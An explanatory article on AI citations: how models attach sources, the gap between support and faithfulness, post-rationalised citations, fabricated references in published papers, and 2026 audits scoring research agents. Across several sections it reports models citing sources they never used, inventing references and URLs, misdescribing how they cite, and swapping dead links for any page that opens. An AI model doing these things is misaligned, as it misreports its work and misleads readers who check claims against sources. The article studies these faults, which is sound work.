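# Citations as a means of checking AI answers, and how models make them unfaithful

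## What a citation promises and how models attach one

A citation in an AI answer is a reference, usually a bracketed number or a link, to a source for the statement beside it. The answers come from large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to predict which words come next. These models write just as fluently when the facts are wrong, and researchers call the resulting false but plausible statements hallucinations. Companies that build search engines, chatbots and research tools on language models add citations largely so that users can check what they read. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that more than a billion people use AI Overviews, the linked summaries shown with Google's search results.

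Readers know citations from human writing, where a footnote ordinarily means that the source supports the sentence and that the author got the sentence from the source. Human authors do sometimes write first and look for a reference later. With a language model, one of these can much more easily be true without the other, because the model can state many facts with no document in its input, and either the model or other software can attach a document afterwards.

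### Why people want sources

Most people who ask an AI system a question cannot redo the work behind the answer. A patient who asks whether two drugs interact cannot rerun the trials, and a tenant who asks about notice periods is unlikely to read the whole statute. Comparing a sentence in the answer with a cited passage takes much less work. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, surveyed 200 people, spread evenly over four generations, about when they would use a search engine and when they would use a chatbot without citations. They preferred the search engine for high-stakes questions and the chatbot for research-heavy tasks with less at stake. Their reasons for choosing search were the variety of sources, knowing where the information came from, and reliability. Many chatbots now search the web themselves, so the preference may well have shifted,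 but the reasons behind it have probably changed less.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that checkable sources matter most to people who rely on AI for information and lack the expertise to judge the underlying documents, and that these people are also the least able to notice when a citation is only decoration.

For a citation to help such a reader, several separate things have to hold, like links in a chain:

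- The source exists. A model can write a reference to a paper, court case or web page that nobody ever published, which is a fabricated citation.
- The reader can open it. A genuine source may sit behind a paywall, or its address may have stopped working.
- The source supports the claim. A real page on the right subject may lack the fact in question or contradict it, and the citation is then misgrounded.
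- The model used the source. The document helped to produce the statement and did not merely turn up beside it.
- Somebody checks. A person, or another program, compares the claim with the source.

A citation can lead to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web, fetched the pages the models cited, and scored each citation on whether the page opened, whether it was on the claim's topic and whether it backed the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 93.7% and 47.7%. The last score is strict because the judge, a language model calibrated against human review, marked a fact as failed whenever it was uncertain. Even so, a reader of those reports who checked only that a link opened a relevant page would have learned little about whether the claim was right.

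Readers may be tempted to stop short of a full check because it takes time. Worledge and her co-authors timed people as they verified answers that ranged from plain quotations to free rewriting. Freely rewritten answers took up to three times as long to check as quotations, but people rated the rewritten answers up to 200% more useful.

None of the scores in *Cited but Not Verified* measures the fourth link, which is whether the model used the source. A reader with a browser and enough time can check whether a source exists, opens and supports the claim, but nothing on the page shows whether the model used it. The reason has to do with where the content of an answer can come from.

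### Retrieval and parametric memory

A language model can draw a fact from its parametric memory or from its context. Parametric memory is whatever the model can state from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text the model receives as input when it answers.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts documents in the model's context before it writes its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used a fairly typical setup. The software cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), picked 30 chunks for each question by matching keywords, re-ranked them with a finer model, and put the best five in the language model's input with the question.

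Retrieval is useful because the documents can be newer and more specialised than anything in the model's weights, and because a person can read them. But the model can still draw on what it learned in training. If a passage states a well-known fact, the model probably has the same fact in its weights, and would write the same words using either source.

Researchers have mostly worked with documents that the model receives at the time of the question. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 126 approaches that bring in outside documents and 25 that rely on what the model's weights contain. For a reader, the important difference between these systems is when the source enters the process, because a document can only influence text that the model writes after receiving it.

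### Citing from memory alone

In the simplest arrangement, the model doesn't search for sources. A user asks a chatbot for an answer with references, and the model writes the author names, title and year as it writes everything else, one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. If the work is famous and was mentioned often in the training data, the reference may be perfect. If not, the model may combine real names with plausible titles. Wallat and colleagues note that models without retrieval, especially the early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors.

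A cited work that does not exist cannot have influenced the answer. A real one could have done so only through training, if its text, or other people's text about it, was among the vast number of documents that shaped the model's weights. The citation is no evidence that this happened, because the model may have learned the fact from an encyclopedia and the title from an unrelated bibliography.

In principle, a developer could train a model to cite its own training data reliably, but there is little work on this. Of the 25 memory-based approaches that Schreieder and colleagues found, 72% only evaluate how existing models behave. They attribute the scarcity of the rest to technical difficulty and poor scalability.

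### Answering first and finding sources afterwards

A second design, which researchers often call generate-then-retrieve, separates writing from citing. The model answers the question, and software then searches for documents that match the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) used a version of this as a baseline. Google's open model Gemma wrote the answer, and software split the answer and a set of relevant documents into sentences. Two matching methods, one based on shared words and the other on similar meaning, then picked out evidence for the answer.

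A document retrieved after the answer is written cannot have influenced it, except perhaps as part of the training data, and the search selects the document because it resembles the answer, not because the model was trained on it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call such citations unfaithful by design. They say the same of a hybrid in which the model reads retrieved passages and writes an answer without references, and a new search then supplies the citations. Some of the passages the model read may well have shaped the answer, but nothing ensures that those are the passages cited.

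Commercial products have used this design openly. The "Double-check response" button in Google's Gemini chatbot, described in an earlier help page, ran a web search on the finished answer and highlighted in green the statements for which it found similar content. Google warned that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". Worledge and colleagues evaluated answers with these links in 2024 and found that only 15.0% of the sentences had proper citations. Google's newer page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, more loosely describes links to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", without claiming that the content supports the response or was used to generate it.

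Some research tools fall in between. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a system in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents to search and a separate agent handles citations. Because such a system searches before it writes, a cited page may have contributed a good deal to the report. But a different agent still decides afterwards which page fits which sentence.

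Citations added after an answer is written can be better in some ways than those added during writing. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two methods across four collections of test questions, almost always with the same small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Human judges found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% where the model cited as it wrote. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing reached 94% on a combined score for accuracy but covered only 27% of the reference sources, whereas citing afterwards scored 75% for accuracy and covered 74% of the sources. They recommend adding citations afterwards as the default for high-stakes work. However, these measures all test whether sources support the claims, so a lawyer or doctor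 who followed this advice would get better-backed statements but no information about where the statements came from.

### Citing while writing

The remaining design is the one most people now picture when they think of AI citations. Software retrieves passages, numbers them and places them in the model's context with instructions to add a marker such as [2] after each statement that passage 2 supports. The model generates the text and markers in one stream.

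A model writes a citation the same way it writes the rest of an answer, by predicting the next token. For example, van Dort and Heuss told Llama 3.1 to use a document and cite it with [1] if it contained relevant information, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it did not, and never to cite information that had not come from the document. The prompt also contained one document, which stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, followed by the question of what Uganda's capital is. The researchers then compared two possible continuations after "Kampala", an opening bracket to start a citation and a full stop to end the sentence without one.

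Here the source could have influenced the answer, because it was in the input when the model wrote "Kampala". But the model could also have produced "Kampala" from its weights and added the bracket for some other reason. The instruction never to do this is only more text in the input, and nothing in the model enforces it. When van Dort and Heuss traced how the network produced the bracket, they found that it depended heavily on a rather shallow cue, whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. They conclude that the process behind the citation can run in parallel to the process behind the answer. They studied one small model and single-fact questions, and larger models may cite differently, but their result does show that a correctly placed bracket is weak evidence that the model took its answer from the source.

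The process can also involve more steps than the model's output suggests. Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer with sources, follows a four-stage template. Before writing the answer, it predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and then which ones it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and writes it again with them. Wallat and colleagues chose this model because its design gave it a better chance of citing faithfully than a method that adds citations after the fact, but they say only that its citations may be faithful, without any guarantee.

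In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) examined how often models attach citations to claims they make from memory. They identified these claims by changing facts in the passages and seeing which answers stayed the same. A minority of claims came from memory, but the four larger of the six models tested cited a passage for between 89% and 100% of them, within a few points of the rate for claims that came from the passages. A model that followed instructions like van Dort and Heuss's would have left the claims from memory uncited.

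A few systems search while the model is writing, whenever it requests more evidence. Schreieder and colleagues put these at 4% of the approaches that use outside documents. As before, a page can influence only the sentences written after it is retrieved.

Asking a model how it arrived at a citation does not reliably show how it did. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, for example how it cites sources.

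### Support, faithfulness and post-rationalisation

Wallat and colleagues gave the field a definition that separates the two meanings of a citation. Take a statement *s* and the set *A* of documents that the model has retrieved as context. A citation that pairs *s* with a document *a* is faithful if

1. *a* belongs to *A*,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

A citation has support when *a* supports *s*, which much of the literature calls correctness. A common test is whether a reasonable reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, *s*". A faithful citation must have support, but support alone doesn't make it faithful. A citation from memory alone, or from a search that ran after the answer, is unfaithful even if its document supports *s*, because that document was never in *A*.

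Papers on this subject define "faithfulness" differently. Some use it to mean agreement between an answer and its documents, which is the same as support. Van Dort and Heuss call a citation faithful when the model's internal computation used the document to construct the answer, and they do not list support as a separate requirement. A citation to a passage that the model misread would therefore count as faithful on their wording, but not on Wallat and colleagues'.

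Wallat and colleagues show the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. The model has two documents in its context: Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites both documents.

The model may have taken "Berlin" from document 1, in which case the citation of that document is faithful. Or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights, as it easily could for a fact this common, and then matched the finished answer to a document that agreed with it. The reader sees the same sentence and the same [1] in both cases, and the document supports the claim in both, so checking the claim against the document can't distinguish them. Anyone who opens document 2, however, will see that its remark about night-life does not establish which city is the capital. The model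 probably cited it because it contains the word "Berlin".

Matching a document to an answer that did not rely on it is called post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the model as writing the answer first and then citing whatever passage looks close enough. The defining feature is that the passage played no part in producing the answer. Word order alone does not reveal this, because a model that cites as it writes always puts the word "Berlin" before its citation marker, even when the citation is faithful.

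Support and influence can each be present or absent, which gives four cases:

| | The document influenced the statement | The document had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the statement** | Faithful: "Berlin" came from document 1 | Post-rationalised but correct: "Berlin" came from memory, and document 1 happens to agree |
| **The document does not support the statement** | Misread: the model drew a wrong statement from a real passage | Post-rationalised and wrong: document 2, cited for containing the word "Berlin" |

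"Causally" is the difficult word in the definition. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract and offer two consequences an experimenter could look for. If somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or draw it from another source, such as a different document or its own memory. If somebody adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should too. Their own experiment tests the second consequence by planting stray phrases in other documents.

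The allowance for "another route" makes the condition about altered information hard to apply. If an experimenter deletes document 1 and the model still answers "Berlin", the model may never have used the document, or it may have used it at first and answered from memory once it was gone. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this as masking, where knowledge in the weights can hide the observable effect of a passage. The paper treats a passage's influence score as a property of the passage and the model together, so the same sentence about Berlin could matter a great deal to a model that lacked the fact and hardly at all to one that had it. Whether a model used its source may therefore have no clear answer for famous facts, but it has a much clearer one for obscure or recent facts that the weights do not contain.

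### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) offer more general terms for the same split in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They noticed that two groups of researchers were using "attribution" for unrelated things. People who worked on language meant finding a source that backs an output (corroborative attribution), while people who worked on explaining models meant finding the training examples that had produced it (contributive attribution).

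The first kind, called corroborative attribution, compares the content of a statement with the content of a source. The standard can be a word-for-word match, a paraphrase, or entailment, where the statement follows logically from the source. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so exactly the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model or a person had written it.

Contributive attribution concerns the difference a source made to one particular model. In the original definition, the source is a training document, and the model is compared with a second model trained on everything except that document. The definition is illustrated with a model that answers 3,475 kilometers when asked how wide the moon is. If the model retrained without a document would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document counts as contributing because the content of the answer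 has changed. If the retrained model would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document does not count because only the wording is different. Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much compute, so in practice researchers estimate the effect.

The idea takes far less computation to apply when the source is a passage in the context, because an experimenter can remove the passage and run the same model again. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the two terms to that setting and gives a misread passage as the case where the distinction is most useful. If a model misinterprets a fact and writes something false, a search for corroboration may return nothing, because no passage supports the claim. A contributive method would return the passage the model misread, which a person needs in order to correct the mistake. If the model relied on its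 training and ignored the context, a contributive method should return no passage.

In these terms, a citation that is faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense is both corroborative and contributive, and its source is a retrieved document. A correct but post-rationalised citation is only corroborative.

Which kind a person needs depends on the task. Worledge and colleagues say fact-checking needs corroboration, while paying authors for the use of their work needs contribution. Legal drafting needs both, because a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract wants sources showing that the terms comply with local law, and also wants to know whether the model borrowed its clauses from contracts written for another state. They place ordinary question answering under corroboration alone, because they think a person can verify the output by examining the sources. Wallat and colleagues disagree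 about legal and medical questions. They argue that the documents in these fields are so complex that checking whether one supports a statement is difficult and error-prone, and that a reader who cannot be sure of the support has more reason to ask whether the model used the document at all.

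## References that do not exist

A fabricated citation fails the first check, which is whether the source exists. Invented court cases made the problem famous, but researchers can count invented scientific papers more accurately because public databases index most of the scientific literature.

### How a model writes a reference to nothing

References are easy to imitate because they list authors, title, venue and year in a fixed order, and each slot has a fairly small set of likely fillers. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model asked for machine-learning papers combines pieces that often occur together in its training text, such as the surname Vaswani, the conference NeurIPS and a few technical terms. If a paper is obscure, the model may have learned what titles in the field sound like but not that particular title, and it writes the imitation as fluently as a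 real reference.

Xu and her co-authors had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science and looked up each reference. The share that matched no real work ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. It also rose with the date given, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. Recent papers have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere, and the newest appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models had little or nothing to reproduce.

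A model could avoid inventing references by answering that it knows of no suitable source. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why models often don't. Next-word prediction favours plausible text over accurate text, and later training on people's ratings of answers can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident reply.

Asking for sources as a precaution can also lead a model to invent them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put topical questions to ten models with and without a request for references. Without the request, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. With it, between 11% and 57% of the references failed the lookup, depending on the model. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent" work than when it asked for "seminal" work.

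These percentages depend on both the model and the task. DeepSeek V3.1 failed on 14% of references in *GhostCite* and 29% in Naser's test. A newer model isn't necessarily better. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 failed more often than Haiku 3.5.

### A test without search

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) measured how the wording of a request affects the references that models produce. They gave four models 144 questions from fields such as medicine and the humanities, without search, and asked for a paragraph with references. The plain prompt asked for five references. Other versions restricted the references to a window of years ending in 2025, asked for a survey of the literature with eight references, or told the model not to claim access to memorised documents. One version combined all three constraints. The models produced 17,443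 references in all.

Software then searched two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the closest record it found for each reference:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement on the year and *v* the similarity of the venue, each between 0 and 1. A reference counted as existing if it scored at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved if it scored in between. No model had an existence rate above 0.475 under any prompt.

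| Share of references found to exist | Plain | Date window | Survey | No claim of memorised documents | All three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring references to fall within a date window hurt the results more than any other single constraint. At most 2.7% of references fell outside the permitted years, but most of those within the window could not be found. A check on dates and formatting would have passed nearly all of them. The survey prompt hurt Qwen but helped Claude Sonnet, perhaps because Sonnet could cite enough standard works to fill a longer list.

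Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. That label covers both real papers with incomplete records and invented ones that happen to resemble an unrelated paper, so it should not be read as "nearly right". When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they found 16 fabricated and 4 real, and could not settle the other 15. Applying those proportions to all the unresolved references raises the best existence rate only to about 0.52. All four models are old and two are small, so the rates probably don't describe current systems, but the weakness on recent work also appears in tests by Naser and by Xu's group.

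### What search changes

Most current products can search, which gives the model real references to copy, but it can still copy them wrongly. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", into full references. With web search alone, the model returned a perfect entry for 28%, found nothing for 30% and put false details into 6.7%. Some of these details were "corrections" of unfamiliar names, such as changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad.

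Szeider then gave the model access to DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The false details disappeared, but when the model typed out the entries itself, 36.5% of them lacked something such as a page number. In the last arrangement, the model only chose the paper, and software copied the entry directly from the database into a file. The entry was perfect in 83% of cases, and in almost all the others it was for a real paper that fitted the description but wasn't the intended one.

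Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind appear to use a similar safeguard. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one version. The software labels each retrieved paper, and the model cites papers by label. A script then rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper and adds the bibliographic details for the rest, so the model never has to write a title. Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through a checker, which flagged seven as especially suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty or missing details. The test was small and informal, but this design should produce few invented references.

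### Invented web addresses

Chatbots and research agents mostly cite web pages, and a link may fail because the page no longer exists or because the model made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell the two cases apart. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive held a copy of the page and as hallucinated if the archive had never saved one.

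Across ten commercial models and agents, 5% to 18% of cited addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in its deep research mode, in which it runs many searches and writes a long report. It cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's deep research agent cited addresses that failed 10.1% of the time, but it invented only 3.5% of its addresses. Most of the dead ones had therefore once worked, which suggests that the agent retrieved real pages from a somewhat outdated index. Four of OpenAI's ordinary chat models with search had fewer failures, between 5% and 9%, but the archive had no record of any of the failed addresses.

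The archive doesn't hold every page, so some "hallucinated" addresses probably belonged to real pages that it never saved. This error pushes the rates up, although Rao and his co-authors call them lower bounds.

Their remedy is urlhealth, an 83-line program that tests whether a link opens and, if it doesn't, checks the archive. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions and replace any link it rejected. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another 10% to 20% of links, the program couldn't determine whether they worked, usually because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds. A model can also pass the check by replacing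 a dead link with any page that opens, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

### How lookup goes wrong

Checking a whole literature works much like checking one answer. Software extracts the references from each paper, searches databases for the titles, and flags a reference when the closest title it finds is too different. People then have to check the flagged references, most of which are false alarms. Xu's team ran 2.2 million references from AI and security conferences through such a program, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and found that 51% were valid, 19% pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 29% were wrong or untraceable.

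Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report a similar result in *HalluCitation Matters*, for which they checked 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, but they confirmed a fabricated reference in only one in ten of these. Scanning errors and odd formatting caused many of the other flags. Such errors rarely occur several times in one paper, so papers with more flags were more likely to contain a fabricated reference. The researchers confirmed one in 5% of papers with a single flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more.

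Lookup can also miss a hallucinated reference. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references in computing-education papers. Of these, 17 gave a real title with invented or wrong authors. One had the correct title, venue and identifier of a well-known paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent scholars who hadn't written it.

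A program that compares only titles, as those of Xu's and Sakai's teams do, would accept a reference with the correct title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors. The formula used by Zhao, Tang and Qian would score that reference 0.80, which is unresolved. Naser's formula gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirms anything that reaches 80, so the same reference would count as real.

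Comparing authors catches these cases but raises more false alarms. Of 828 author mismatches that Denny's team examined by hand, 229 arose because the publisher's database had garbled a reference that was correct in the paper. *GhostCite* suggests that asking a language model to judge references can't replace this work. The 13 models it tested judged 100 references, half of them valid, and averaged 38% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing.

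### Fabricated references in published papers

Despite these difficulties, the audits all found that fabricated references are getting into print more often. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Two were mainly unfinished templates, one with "Firstname Lastname" as its author. The most deceptive references gave a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who only clicked the link would have seen a genuine publication. Ansari counted this as the main fault in 4 references and a secondary fault in 29.

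At the language-processing conferences, Sakai and his co-authors found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. The 30 references that Denny's team confirmed came from 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the count rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tracked the share of 111 million references that matched no known work, instead of judging references one by one. They treated the share from before chatbots as ordinary error and attributed anything above it to language models. For 2025, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references across arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Most of the increase came from papers with a few bad references among many good ones. Authors accepting a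 model's suggestions without checking each one would explain this better than a small group of people faking whole papers.

The number of fabricated references is less certain than the upward trend. Tay reports that an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues confirmed 4,046 of them in PubMed Central papers from 2023 to early 2026. Zhao and Wang's group estimate about twice as many in that archive for August 2025 alone. Confirming individual cases misses some, while an estimated excess may include other kinds of errors. The *Lancet* audit also found that the share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

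### Who checks

Whether a reference exists is the easiest thing to check about a citation. The databases Naser queried took a median of 1.2 seconds to respond for each reference, and a person needs only a title and a search engine. Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading it, and checking whether it influenced the answer requires experiments on the model.

Many researchers don't look up references to check that they exist. Xu's team surveyed researchers and found that 41.5% of the 94 with usable responses pasted reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake. The sample is small, and actual habits may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence. Of all respondents, 91.5% held authors responsible for accuracy, which gives others little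 reason to check. Reviewers face dozens of references per paper, but a submission system could look them up automatically, and 70% of respondents strongly supported that.

Moderators and journals currently miss most non-existent references. Zhao and Wang's group estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their non-existent references remained in the published version.

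Some venues now penalize authors for hallucinated references. In May 2026 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output, such as hallucinated references. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv finds such papers through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, and some suspended authors must then get work through peer review before they can post it. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Denny and his co-authors note that some computing-education venues now reject papers with fabricated references before review.

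Sakai's team argue against immediately penalizing authors for false references, because an author may have copied one from a database or another paper. Xu's group found the same wrong title in 16 papers and traced it to the "cite" button on a conference website. Invented works can also spread through copying. Google Scholar lists a growing number of them only because other papers cite them, so a hurried author who looks one up will find an entry. Even Zhao and Wang's software accepts a title if Google Scholar shows consistent citations to it from several papers, so an invented work will pass once enough papers copy the reference.

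## Whether the cited source supports the claim

After confirming that a source exists, someone still has to read it and judge how much of the claim it reasonably supports.

### "According to this source"

Most researchers build on a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). When a system supplies a set *P* of passages with a statement *s*, the statement is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

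An annotator may need context from the conversation to apply the test. In the paper's main example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it answers "he was 25 years old". Those words don't identify the man or the year, so the annotator first has to restore the full meaning, that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The cited passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month the album came out, November 1968. The statement passes because a reader can work out his age from those dates, even though the passage doesn't mention it.

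Other cases are less clear. A passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and her co-authors note that such background knowledge varies from person to person, so two careful annotators could disagree.

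AIS doesn't test whether a statement is true. If a system accurately repeats a mistake from a bad web page, the statement passes, and Rashkin's team leave the quality of the source to other tests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, therefore treats the credibility of the sources, the grounding of the statements and the accuracy of the answers separately. AIS also can't show whether the model used the source.

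### Recall and precision

AIS judges one statement at a time. To score whole answers, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built ALCE, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with scoring rules) that they present in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. An entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, takes the place of the listener. Write φ(*p*, *s*) = 1 if the classifier finds that passage *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. ALCE treats each sentence as a statement and computes two scores:

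- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and the statement's other citations entail *s* without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant.

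Suppose a model writes four sentences about an invented lighthouse and attaches five citations.

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874 and is 31 metres tall [1][2]. | Passage 1 gives the year, passage 2 the height | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| The keeper left in 1962, when the lamp became automatic [3][4]. | Passage 3 gives both facts, passage 4 only the change to the lamp | 1 | 1 and 0 |
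| A storm in 1987 broke the lamp and flooded the cottage [5]. | Passage 5 reports the broken lamp but no flood | 0 | 0 |
| The tower opened to visitors in 2003. | No citation | 0 | none |

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%, and precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 60%. Passages 1 and 2 each contain only half of the first sentence, but both count as relevant because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. Passage 4 scores 0 because passage 3 is enough on its own. Passage 5 scores 0 even though half of the sentence that cites it is right.

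A system could score almost perfectly on both measures by copying the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore also scores how natural the text is and whether it contains the right answers. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, about half of what the ChatGPT and GPT-4 models of 2023 wrote lacked full support from its citations.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the first well-known audit of commercial products, used people instead of a classifier. Liu and his colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 and had 34 annotators compare the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The standard was strict because it required a source for every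 statement about the world, however obvious.

They also found that answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. They suspect that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with material that didn't address the question. The figures describe products from the first months of AI search, so they are weak evidence about current ones, but later audits still use the two measures.

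### Research agents in 2026

Deep research agents have a harder task than those early search engines because they must combine dozens of pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller et al., May 2026) used 130 research questions. Software matched each sentence of a report to its citations and tested the links, and a language model judged whether the sources were relevant and supported the sentence. The full results for the 14 models show how far the scores for links, relevance and support diverge.

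| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
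| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Rao and colleagues found more failures, 5% to 18% of links, but they tested mostly older models. Factual support ranged from 39% to 77% among the 11 closed frontier models. The three open models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores are based on much less text.

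Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, so the table gives little reason to assume that newer models score higher. All of the models in it have since been overtaken, and the newest ones may do better.

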